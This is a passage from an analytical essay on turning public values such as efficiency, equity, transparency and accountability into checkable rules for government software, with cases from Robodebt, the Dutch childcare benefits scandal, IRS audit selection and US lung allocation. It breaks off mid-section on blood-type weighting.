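Reasoning from similar cases is only partly programmable. Once someone has defined what counts as similar, software can find the past claims most like a new one and show how officials decided them. But two tenants may have the same rent and income while one of them is nursing a dying parent, which the form has no box for. A language model could find this in the letters on file. Still, if Thacher and Rein are right that a sound judgment may lack fully stated reasons, a check can test whether the official looked at comparable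 cases and recorded how this one differs, but not the judgment itself.

Escalation, which sends certain cases to a person, is simple to program, but it is hard to choose those cases and to make sure that the person's attention improves the decision. Compensation can be a formula, such as £10 for each week of delay after the tenth day. Automation might help, because running a compensation scheme by hand is expensive. De Graaf reports that after gas extraction caused earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen, the bureaucracy cost 74 cents for every euro of compensation paid. The check should cover whether compensation is delivered as well as whether it is promised. When Rotterdam's harbour expanded over a nature reserve, the plan included restoring wildlife elsewhere, but this never happened.

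Deliberately vague policy cannot be written as a machine-checkable rule. Elected politicians can instruct an agency to recover debts "proportionately" and leave staff to work out what that means. A programmer given the same instruction must enter a percentage, and so settles a dilemma that the politicians chose to avoid.

### Favouring one value: the Netherlands and Australia

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt both involved software, but the software went wrong in different ways.

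Under the Dutch law of 2014, any mistake, however small, made the whole benefit repayable. A parent who had received €12,000, including €200 too much, could owe all of it. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed the combined wish to administer benefits efficiently and prevent fraud. It found that the legislation left "little scope, if any, for taking account of people's individual circumstances", as quoted by de Graaf.

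Every safeguard that might have corrected the law gave way to fraud prevention. Tax officials manually reviewed the claims that the risk-selection software had picked, but seldom changed the result. A worried team leader consulted lawyers, who found everything compliant. Someone in the social affairs ministry drafted a proposal to limit how much the state could recover, but another fraud case was in the news and the draft never reached the minister. Parents who went to the highest administrative court nearly always lost, and the court later admitted that the judicial system had failed them. Escalation could not help because every higher office treated fraud prevention as a political instruction that it had no right to question.

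Counts of the people affected vary by source and date. The figure of more than 26,000 wrongly labelled parents comes from a 2021 article by Ranchordas and Scarcella. De Graaf also cites an estimate published by Koppenjan in 2022 that 1,675 children were taken from their homes.

In Australia the government favoured saving money, and the damage came from averaging people's annual income. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 of the year's 26 fortnights, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13. He truthfully reported zero income for each fortnight on benefits, but the tax record showed only his annual total of A$26,000. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If his benefit was A$600 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 would have ended it, the calculation produced a debt of A$7,800 that he did not owe.

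A careless check would have passed this calculation, because the 26 averaged amounts add up to exactly the A$26,000 on the tax return. But the timing was wrong, and entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. A better rule would raise a debt only on evidence of pay in the fortnight concerned, and otherwise return "undetermined". Somebody would then have had to obtain the payslips, which was the work the government had cut back. Hatipoğlu, in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, observes that Robodebt moved the work, the burden of proof and the risk onto welfare recipients, including people who had difficulty using the online system. Part of the expected saving therefore depended on shifting these burdens to claimants.

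De Graaf cites evidence that the government spent several years ignoring signs that the scheme was unlawful before the federal court ruled against it. A royal commission also found the scheme neither fair nor legal in its July 2023 report.

A check against the statute could have stopped Robodebt, since the law did not allow debts on that basis. The same check would have passed most of the Dutch debts, because the statute, as officials and judges read it, was itself cruel. A Dutch check would have had a minimum protection to enforce only if the legislature had written one into the law, such as a cap on recovery at the overpaid sum.

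### Who may settle a conflict

Hatipoğlu argues that ranking fiscal responsibility, social protection and dignity is a political judgment, which a government cannot derive from any dataset. In a democracy, the legislature is therefore the first place to look for that judgment. If a statute settles a conflict, neither an agency nor its software may settle it differently, even when the result would be kinder. But legislators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes avoid hard choices on purpose.

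Ministers can set priorities within the law and must answer for them in parliament. But they also react to headlines, and their staff may take a minister's signal further than anyone intended. Officials know the cases best and have good reason to want discretion, but they are unelected. Dutch officials thought they had so little authority that they kept applying a policy even though some of them could see it was causing harm.

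Software suppliers have the weakest claim to settle these conflicts, since they have neither a mandate from voters nor a duty to claimants, but they can end up deciding a great deal through default settings. In the UK, according to Hatipoğlu, an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, and official figures showed that two-thirds of the high-risk referrals were legitimate. Parliament would probably debate that error rate at length if it appeared in a bill, but in a fraud model it can result from a threshold that an engineer set during testing.

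A workable approach would assign each decision according to the source of the value involved. The legislature decides whatever involves a statutory right, such as the time a claimant has to reply. A minister or the head of the agency sets the fraud threshold and signs for it, and the office controls matters such as the wording of letters. The supplier builds what they decide and has to ask when an instruction is too vague to program. The *Green Book* divides roles similarly. Its analysts set out options and trade-offs for decision makers but do not choose the government's objectives.

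A large system contains thousands of settings, and ministers cannot approve them all, nor should they try. Stewart (2009), in *Public Policy Values*, observes that many administrative routines exist to avoid value conflicts that "would otherwise paralyse us". The agency could instead test each important setting at several levels on past cases and escalate only those where the choice of level noticeably changes who gains and who loses.

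Routine also has a danger, which Stewart calls technicization. Steenhuisen quotes her definition of it as the tendency, partly inevitable and partly chosen, for value conflicts "to be dealt with by technical means". Technical language can push a value out of the discussion without anyone arguing against it. People in a benefits office might begin by asking whether it is right to put honest claimants under suspicion. Once there is a model, they might stop asking that and discuss sensible technical questions instead, such as whether the threshold should be 70 or 80, and later whether a newer model is more accurate.

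Technicization can happen without software. De Graaf recounts that at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dutch government took advice from a team of only medical experts and justified most of its decisions by saying it was following that advice. But lockdowns also affected personal freedom and livelihoods, on which virologists have no special authority. Even an openly stated trade-off can narrow a debate. Equitable Growth's *Today’s big U.S. economic trade-off isn’t equality or efficiency* argues that Okun's question of how much to tax the rich to help the poor draws attention to technocratic remedies and away from what is happening in the economy.

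A value-conformance check could make this worse, because a "pass" looks like a technical finding even when the rule behind it reflects a contested choice. It could also help, because anyone can dispute a published threshold more easily than a clerk's private habit of distrusting certain claimants, which is hard to see. But people can't judge a threshold of 80 unless they know its effect. The published rule should therefore include, beside the number, a statement that it puts two sound claims under investigation for each unsound one, and the name of the person who accepted that ratio.

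## Measuring efficiency, equity, transparency and accountability

A rule that delays every suspension for 14 days is easy to test because a machine can count days. Most of the values on an office's list are harder to measure. Before the office can set a minimum for a value or give it a weight, someone has to choose a metric, a number that stands for the value.

### From a value to a requirement

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 as a tool for turning values into testable requirements. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) divides it into three levels. The top level is a value, such as equity. The middle level consists of norms, which describe what respecting the value means in one setting. A benefits office might adopt the norm that innocent claimants should run the same risk of suspicion wherever they live. The bottom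 level consists of requirements precise enough to build and test. For example, the share of innocent claimants whom the system flags may not differ by more than two percentage points between any two districts in a quarter.

Before writing a norm, people have to agree on a conception of the value. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after some time. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. Privacy can also mean that information flows only where people consider it appropriate, so that a doctor may see a diagnosis but an employer may not. In that case, the designers have to establish what people consider appropriate before they can build it into the app. An app that protects privacy in one of these senses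 could easily fail a test for another.

Writing the norm and the requirement involves further choices. The office could equally have interpreted equity as giving the most help to claimants who struggle with the form. The requirement compares districts and allows a gap of two points, but it could have compared age groups or allowed a gap of only one point. It also does not specify whether a flag counts if a clerk dismisses it within the hour. Any of these details can turn a pass into a fail on the same cases.

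Reviewers can also use the hierarchy from the bottom up. They can ask what an old requirement is for, and so recover a norm and a value that nobody wrote down. This is useful for an office that inherits software full of unexplained thresholds.

People who disagree about values can sometimes agree on a requirement. One official may support the 14-day delay because it is fair, and another because it prevents expensive appeals. Specifying a value differently can also remove a conflict. Publishing a fraud model would help people evade it, but the office could tell each claimant after the investigation which facts triggered the flag. Van de Poel accepts this method only if the new specification still respects the underlying value. Otherwise, an office could define transparency as whatever it already discloses.

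### Candidate metrics and how they fail

The table lists possible metrics for the imagined benefits office, with a way in which each could look good while the value suffers.

| Value | Metric | Data needed | How the value can still suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Cost per decided claim | Staff hours, software bills, number of decisions | Hasty refusals are cheap for the office, but the tribunal bears the cost of the appeals |
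| Efficiency | Median days to a decision | Dates of application and decision | The hardest claims wait for months without changing the median |
| Efficiency | Share of investigations that find nothing | Result of each investigation | The office counts people who never replied as being in the wrong |
| Equity | Gap between groups in the share of people flagged | Group and flag status of every claimant | The office closes the gap by flagging more innocent people in the other group |
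| Equity | Gap between groups in the share of innocent people flagged | The same, plus random checks of claims that the system did not flag | A frozen payment costs people in one group a late fee and people in the other their homes |
| Transparency | Share of refusal letters that give a reason | The letters | The reason is too vague to dispute |
| Transparency | Share of claimants who can say which fact they would dispute | A comprehension test with a sample of claimants | The reason is clear but is not what led to the refusal |
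| Accountability | Share of decisions with a named official | Case log | The official has no power to change the decision |
| Accountability | Share of appeals that the office loses | Appeal records | Few people know how to appeal, or the courts defer to the office |
| Accountability | Share of lost appeals after which the office reopens similar cases | Rulings, linked to the rule in dispute | The office settles strong appeals early to avoid a ruling |

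The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that yield no extra revenue, because a low rate suggests that it is auditing the right people. But *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the IRS also counts an audit as a success if the taxpayer does not respond or sends too little evidence. Suppose that of 100 audits, 40 find a real error, 20 find nothing, and 40 get no response. The official no-change rate would be 20 per cent, although a third of the people who responded had done nothing wrong.

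Many people don't respond to audits of the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of EITC audits by post in which up to 75 per cent ended in a finding against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, undeliverable mail or an insufficient answer. The IRS uses past results to plan new audits, so it may select people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without the non-response cases, and the IRS agreed.

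A transparency metric can also fail. A letter that says "you do not meet the income condition" passes the first transparency test in the table because it gives a reason. But the tenant cannot tell which month's income the office used or whether it counted her sister's wages, so she has nothing specific to appeal against. In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, de Fine Licht (2025) argues that people must be able to understand an explanation in practice and that harmful decisions need a route of appeal. He treats faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches how the system reached its decision, as a separate condition. An office therefore needs at least two metrics, one for whether real claimants understand the letters and another for whether the decision changes when the stated fact is changed in a copy of the case.

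Accountability is probably the hardest of the four to measure, because it depends on whether someone outside the office can make it answer for its decisions. During the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents nearly always lost in the highest administrative court, so a measure based on the tax authority's record there would have wrongly rated it as highly accountable.

### When fairness metrics conflict

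The two equity metrics in the table can lead to opposite conclusions, and so can others that sound equally reasonable. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit, and the system flags applications that it predicts contain serious errors. Group A has 8,000 applicants, and 10 per cent of them have made such an error. Group B has 2,000 applicants, and 20 per cent of them have. In each group, the system catches 45 per cent of the errors, and half of its flags are correct.

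| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants with serious errors | 800 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 360 (45%) | 180 (45%) |
| Innocent applicants | 7,200 | 1,600 |
| Innocent applicants flagged | 360 (5%) | 180 (11.25%) |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and guilty applicants are equally likely to be flagged in both. But an innocent applicant in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

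This follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group with serious errors, the catch rate the share of those errors that the system flags, and precision the share of flags that are right. In a group of N people, the system makes p × N × catch rate correct flags. For each correct flag it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, which is one wrong flag per correct flag when precision is 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrongful flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N innocent people gives:

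wrongful-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × catch rate

This is 1/9 × 1 × 0.45, or 5 per cent, for group A and 1/4 × 1 × 0.45, or 11.25 per cent, for group B. If precision and the catch rate are the same in both groups, only the first term can differ, and it is larger in the group where errors are more common.

Suppose the office decides that the rate in group B must also be 5 per cent, which allows 80 wrongful flags instead of 180. If precision stays at 50 per cent, the system can make only 80 correct flags, so it catches 80 of the group's 400 errors instead of 180. To keep catching 180, it needs a precision of 180 out of 260, or about 69 per cent, in group B, which requires better information about those applicants. The office could also equalise the rates by raising group A's to match group B's, which means wrongly flagging 810 people in group A. That would put another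 450 innocent people under suspicion without helping anyone in group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this identity in 2017 in work on software that predicts reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related result for risk scores in 2016. They showed that, in general, a given score cannot mean the same probability in each group if innocent people must also have the same average score in every group, and guilty people likewise. The exceptions are when errors are equally common in both groups, so that p no longer differs, and when prediction is perfect, so that there are no wrongful flags.

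A benefits office cannot predict perfectly, but it may be able to reduce unequal error rates. Perhaps group B makes more mistakes because the form confuses people with irregular wages. If a better form cut group B's error rate to 10 per cent, the same catch rate and precision would give a wrongful-flag rate of 5 per cent in both groups. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, recommends looking for such causes instead of adding a mathematical constraint afterwards. Cursor, her university's news site, reports in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that she concluded the methods can measure the size of a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified or which population to compare with.

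If the cause can't be removed, someone has to choose a metric. Equalising wrongful flags, as Amsterdam tried to do with its welfare-fraud model, protects innocent people, while equal precision keeps investigators from wasting more time on one group than on the other. Equalising wrongful flags is the better choice for a system that can stop someone's rent money, because a wrongful flag harms an innocent tenant much more than it harms the investigator whose time it wastes.

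The office can sometimes avoid the choice. De Fine Licht suggests discarding any system that is worse than an alternative under every plausible reading of a vague value. Suppose a rival system catches 50 per cent of errors in each group with a precision of 60 per cent. It wrongly flags about 3.7 per cent of innocent people in group A and 8.3 per cent in group B. Group B's rate is still 2.25 times group A's, but both rates are lower than before and the gap in percentage points is smaller, so the office can replace the old system without first settling what fairness means.

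All this assumes that the office knows how many errors it missed. Normally it learns whether an application contains errors only if it investigates the applicant, and if it has investigated group B more heavily, it will have found more errors there. It needs to check a random sample of applications, including ones that look sound.

### How the choice of target changed US tax audits

The IRS conducts random audits, which have allowed researchers to test different ways of choosing whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year, along with nearly 72,000 random audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and tested the method on a subset of people whose self-reported race they knew. They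 found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Much of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The software that selected them for audit did not use race, but Black claimants still faced more audits than non-Black claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

Elzayn and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants to audit. One method targeted overclaimed credits, which was the stated purpose of the main IRS program. Another targeted underreported tax from any source. They tested each method both with a realistic prediction model and with perfect knowledge of what an audit would find.

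| Method of selection | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

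Changing the target reversed the racial gap and raised the amount detected per audit by about 70 per cent. The two targets select different errors. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Auditors found this error on about 27 per cent of returns from Black claimants and 16 per cent of returns from other claimants. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit. These people were disproportionately non-Black.

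Under the new target, the prediction model would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, a wider gap than perfect knowledge of who owes the most would produce. Both the old system and its proposed replacement would therefore fail a check that limited the difference in audit rates. Anyone defending the replacement has to argue that the remaining difference reflects who owes the most, and the results only partly support that argument.

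The new target would also make audits more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Such returns would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of the EITC returns audited, and the cost of EITC audits would rise nearly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed budget would have to audit fewer people.

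Black and colleagues found similar effects across income groups. They simulated about 1.1 million audits a year, first choosing the taxpayers most likely to have underreported by at least $200. A random forest, which is a flexible type of model, found $3.05 billion this way and selected almost nobody in the top fifth of incomes. A random forest trained to predict the amount owed found $10.22 billion and moved audits towards richer people. Forcing the original model to satisfy standard fairness metrics worked much worse. Requiring equal catch rates across income groups cut its revenue to $0.69 billion, and it still audited too few of the richest taxpayers.

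But predicting amounts also meant auditing more innocent people. The share of audits that found no significant underreporting rose from 3.5 to 23.3 per cent, or from roughly 40,000 people a year to 260,000. And when Black and colleagues replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million, the model that predicted amounts brought in $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the other model, because audits of rich taxpayers cost so much. Whether the better target also raises more revenue therefore depends on the size of the budget. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half, which is a reason to enlarge the budget.

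### What the tax agency has done since

The IRS (2023) wrote to Congress that its own work had validated the general results, and announced a first round of changes to how it selected EITC cases. It also stopped drawing a fixed number of cases from groups of returns whose makeup changes during the tax season, according to U.S. Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). Early filers differ from late ones, so a fixed quota had sometimes led the agency to audit weak cases.

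The largest change was in the number of audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53 per cent from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots of machine-learning models. One of the machine-learning models selects returns with doubtful business expenses for audit by post, which could reduce the cost of the more expensive kind of audit.

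Whether this counts as progress on equity depends on the metric. If the IRS halved its audits but chose people as before, the rates of 3.00 and 1.04 per cent would fall to about 1.5 and 0.5. The gap would shrink from two percentage points to one, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to be audited.

As of May 2025, the IRS had not said which of these it wanted to reduce, or by how much. Its officials believed that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. In van de Poel's terms, this is a norm without a requirement. TIGTA reported that the IRS had set no goals for reducing disparities by race or any other attribute, and warned that without such goals the IRS could not evaluate its efforts. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

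The IRS has since lost much of its capacity for expensive audits. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, when the agency shed thousands of auditors and other staff (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Daniel Hood, *Accounting Today*, 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on those two groups. The rate of improper payments on refundable tax credits rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). Fewer audits may have contributed to this rise, but the two trends alone do not establish that.

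### Equity in a city government

For *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration* (2025), Zhang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 36 employees from ten departments of a large US city between 2021 and 2022. The city's Equity Office defined equity as a state in which race no longer indicates a person's quality of life. Most employees accepted that definition, but some described equity as treating everybody the same, while others thought it could mean spending more on one person so that she reached the same outcome as another. A metric based on one of these two views could count success under the other as a failure.

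Federal law also prevented the city from using race to decide who got help. The housing department wanted to consider race when it distributed money to prevent displacement, but switched to low income on the advice of the city's lawyers. Other departments used neighbourhood measures such as gaps in tree cover. Employees knew these proxies were imperfect. One said they left out "some people who experienced harm who are never repaired". The department responsible for flood protection found that areas with low average risk contained households at high risk of displacement.

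Missing data was another problem. The flood department had once relied on calls to the city's complaints line to decide where to work, until staff realised that the callers were mostly people who spoke English, had time to phone and trusted the city. An efficiency metric based on how fast the city answered those calls would have worsened the bias. More detailed data would help, but it can put people's privacy at risk. The transport department published anonymised records of scooter trips and withdrew them after a researcher showed that he could identify individual riders.

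Even a good metric may have no effect if nobody has to act on it. The Equity Office had ten staff for a workforce of more than ten thousand. Departments could delay its assessments without consequence and ignore its recommendations. Its representative was still wary of making the assessments compulsory, partly because a department might treat one completed assessment as permanent approval.

The study covers a single city. A representative of the Equity Office sat in on the first round of interviews, which may have made people more guarded. Zhang and colleagues interviewed the departments without the office present in the second round, and most employees still endorsed the office's definition.

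### When people are judged by the metric

Attaching consequences to a metric creates a different problem, because people start trying to improve the number rather than the performance it is meant to measure. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who grouped administrative values into three families in his earlier work, described this in a 2006 article on English health care. In the early 2000s the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based largely on a few targets, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs.

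Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some reported suspiciously many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, and an inquiry found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so some hospitals kept people waiting outside in ambulances, where the four hours had not yet started. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients were thought to have lost some of their sight as a result.

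Reported waiting times in England fell sharply, and some of the improvement was surely real. Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of it was, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. They argued that governing by targets means assuming that the measured part of a service can represent the whole, and that gaming the targets will not undo the gains.

An office that automates its work can use the same tricks. If a supplier's contract rewards decisions within 30 days, its software might request another document on day 29 and restart the clock. This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers who tune a system to shorten the median wait may produce one that always takes the easy claims first, and they may not notice unless someone also measures the longest waits.

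Random inspections and interviews with claimants make gaming harder, because the office can't prepare for them as it can for a known target. Bevan and Hood recommended making measurement less predictable for the same reason. But in a benefits office, a secret metric would conflict with transparency, because claimants couldn't find out what standard the office had to meet. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard but not the inspection date or the cases inspectors will examine.

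## Combining several values in one rule: limits, priorities and weights

Once an office has a metric for each value, it can write a single rule that ranks its options. It can maximise one value subject to minimums on the others, put the values in strict order of priority, or add up their weighted scores. These methods can select different options from the same scores, so choosing a method is also a choice about values.

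### Three forms of rule

Let v₁(x) be the score of option x on the first value, v₂(x) its score on the second, and so on. A rule with minimums has this form:

choose the x with the highest v₁(x), among those with v₂(x) ≥ m₂, v₃(x) ≥ m₃, …

A benefits office might choose the cheapest way of handling claims among those that give every claimant 14 days to reply and answer 90 per cent of calls. The office doesn't have to decide what a day of reply time is worth in money, and no saving can justify giving claimants less than 14 days. But a plan that answers 89.9 per cent of calls is rejected however cheap it is, and a plan that answers 99 per cent is ranked no higher for exceeding the minimum. The minimums may also be so high that no plan meets them all, in which case the rule needs a further instruction about which minimum to relax.

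*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) applies this form to a mathematical model of regions that merge their waiting lists for organs. Merging wastes fewer organs, but a policy that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions would do better alone. Okada therefore looks for the most efficient policy that leaves no region worse off than it would be alone, and gives a procedure that approximates this policy as closely as the user likes.

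In a strict priority order, option x beats option y if

v₁(x) > v₁(y), or v₁(x) = v₁(y) and v₂(x) > v₂(y), and so on down the list.

A strict priority order compares options on the first value and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. The office only has to rank its values, which is easier than defending a numerical weight for each, and anyone can follow the result. But if the first metric is a fraud score with two decimal places, ties will be rare and hardship, in second place, will almost never affect a decision. Grouping the scores into broad bands creates more ties, but if a band starts at 80, a claim that scores 80 goes ahead of every claim that scores 79, regardless of hardship.

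A weighted sum gives each option a total:

S(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x)

The weights w add up to 100 per cent, and each r is a rating scale, a function that turns a fact about the case into points. Every value counts in every decision, and a large gain on one can outweigh a small loss on another. But a high score on one value can also make up for total failure on another, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks the two can't be measured on a common scale.

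With a weighted sum, people can also see how much each value counts against the others. *Development and clinical implementation of a local automated kidney allocation platform* describes software that gives a patient 0.1 points for each month of waiting, 5 points for being a child, and 16 points for having antibodies against more than 98 per cent of donors. Being a child is therefore worth 50 months of waiting, and the antibodies are worth 160 months, or more than 13 years. Someone who finds that excessive can dispute the specific weight. The platform also puts a strict priority above the weights by moving urgent patients to the top of the list whatever their score.

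Such mixtures are often sensible. A benefits office could set minimums for whatever the law guarantees each claimant, then use weights to rank the options that meet them.

### A compromise that no weights can select

A weighted sum cannot select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose the office is choosing how to advise claimants and has scored three options from 0 to 10.

| Option | Efficiency | Equity |
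|---|---|---|
| Website only | 10 | 0 |
| Website and telephone line | 4 | 4 |
| Home visits for everyone | 0 | 10 |

If efficiency has weight w and equity has weight 1 − w, the website totals 10w, the middle option 4 and home visits 10(1 − w). The middle option beats the website only if w is below 0.4 and beats home visits only if w is above 0.6, so no weight selects it. As the office raises w, its choice switches from home visits to the website at 0.5. A strict priority order never selects the middle option either, but a minimum of 3 on each value rules out the other two.

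A defender of weights could reply that the telephone line, as the middle option, should lose. If the office offered only home visits for half the year and only the website for the other half, it would average 5 on each value, which is better than the telephone line's 4. If the telephone line had scored 6 on each, it would have won under equal weights. This reply works where averages are what matter. It is less convincing to a claimant who can't use the website and needs advice when nothing else is available.

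The office can also reach the compromise by changing the rating scale. Suppose it decides that the first few points of a value matter most, and replaces each score with its square root. With the same equal weights as before, the website and the home visits now total 1.58 each and the telephone line totals 2, so the middle option wins. Anyone checking how a weighted rule settles a conflict therefore has to read the scales as well as the weights. The American system for allocating donor lungs has demonstrated this twice since 2023.

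### From distance boundaries to a lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), supervised by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), sets the order in which American patients are offered donor organs. Lungs are scarce. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, 3,710 people joined the waiting list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors. Federal rules require the network to favour the most urgent patients, make the best use of each organ, promote access and place organs efficiently. These aims conflict whenever the sickest suitable patient is far away.

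Until 2023 the network resolved the conflict mainly with boundaries. From 2017 it offered lungs first to candidates within 250 nautical miles (about 288 miles) of the donor hospital, and only then to those in wider circles. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the network's board, explains that the rules sorted candidates into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type, then ranked them within each class. A candidate 249 nautical miles away with the donor's blood type came before a much sicker candidate 251 nautical miles away with a different but compatible one.

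This was a strict priority order, and its effect was hard to see. The network commissioned a statistical analysis to find the weights that would best reproduce the old ranking for adult donors, which was a new way for it to look at its rules. The weights were 81 per cent for proximity, 10 for medical priority, 5 for blood type and 4 for age.

### Setting the weights

To replace the boundaries with a score, the network's lung committee asked people to compare goals two at a time in an online exercise that ended in October 2020. A standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, turned their answers into weights. Participants generally gave priority to children, survival and patients whose biology makes them hard to match. All groups ranked efficient placement lower except people associated with organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals.

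Only 196 people took part, and most had presumably heard of the exercise through the network's website, professional societies and patient groups, so the results reflect the views of the lung transplant community rather than the public. The committee followed the results for most goals but gave past living donors a weight of 5 per cent instead of about 12, because very few of them ever need a lung.

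The committee also used simulations to estimate the effects of the weights. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) simulated each set of weights ten times, using data on people on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. The table compares the old rules with three sets of weights that treat survival before and after transplant equally but differ in the weight they give to placement efficiency.

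| Simulated result | Old rules | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance, nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 283 | 236 |
| Lungs expected to travel by air | 81% | 79% | 73% | 69% |

This is much easier to discuss than a percentage alone. Moving from 10 to 15 per cent would shorten the median journey by 70 miles but result in about nine more deaths over the two years. The committee chose 10 per cent. It could have reduced deaths on the waiting list to 231 by giving waiting-list survival twice the weight of survival after transplant, but the combined survival figures were best when the two had equal weight.

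The resulting Composite Allocation Score took effect on 9 March 2023. The table includes the weights that replaced the originals in May 2026.

| Goal | Weight in 2023 | Weight from May 2026 | Shape of the rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 | Steep curve that favours people with little time left |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 | Straight line, up to five years |
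| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.17 | Steep curves for blood type, antibodies and height |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 | All or nothing, for children and for past living donors |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | Points fall with distance |

A computer calculates the score to four decimal places and ranks the candidates for each donor. The system is a scoring rule, not an AI agent, although its survival figures come from statistical models. Staff at the procurement organisation make the offers, and transplant programmes can refuse them.

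The scales contain choices as important as the weights. If a patient can expect to live t days of the next year without a transplant, the 2023 score awards this many points for urgency:

25 × (25^(1 − t/365) − 1) / 24

Someone expected to live half the year gets about 4.2 of the 25 points, instead of the 12.5 a straight line would give. The committee argued that losing a day removes a quarter of the time in which an offer could come for someone with four days left, but only a hundredth for someone with 100 days. It used a straight line for survival after transplant because it considered each extra day of life equally valuable there.

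Shin and colleagues warn that the steep curve may give priority to people who are too ill to benefit. They also report that in the network's two-year monitoring, short-term survival after transplant was similar before and after the change, so the harm they warn about has not clearly appeared.

OPTN also reported a 16 per cent higher transplant rate one year after the change. But the number of registrations for which doctors requested at least one exception to the patient's score rose from 38 to 120, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. This rise suggests that doctors thought the formula misjudged some of their patients.

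### The blood type O correction

The first serious failure involved blood type. People with type O can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, while people with other types can also receive type O lungs. The old rules protected type O patients by placing candidates with the donor's own blood type ahead of those with a different but compatible type. The new score replaced that protection with points and gave blood type a weight of 5 per cent.

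In practice it had much less. The committee used one curve for every biological disadvantage. For a patient who is incompatible with a share p of donors, the formula is:

5 × (100^p − 1) / 99

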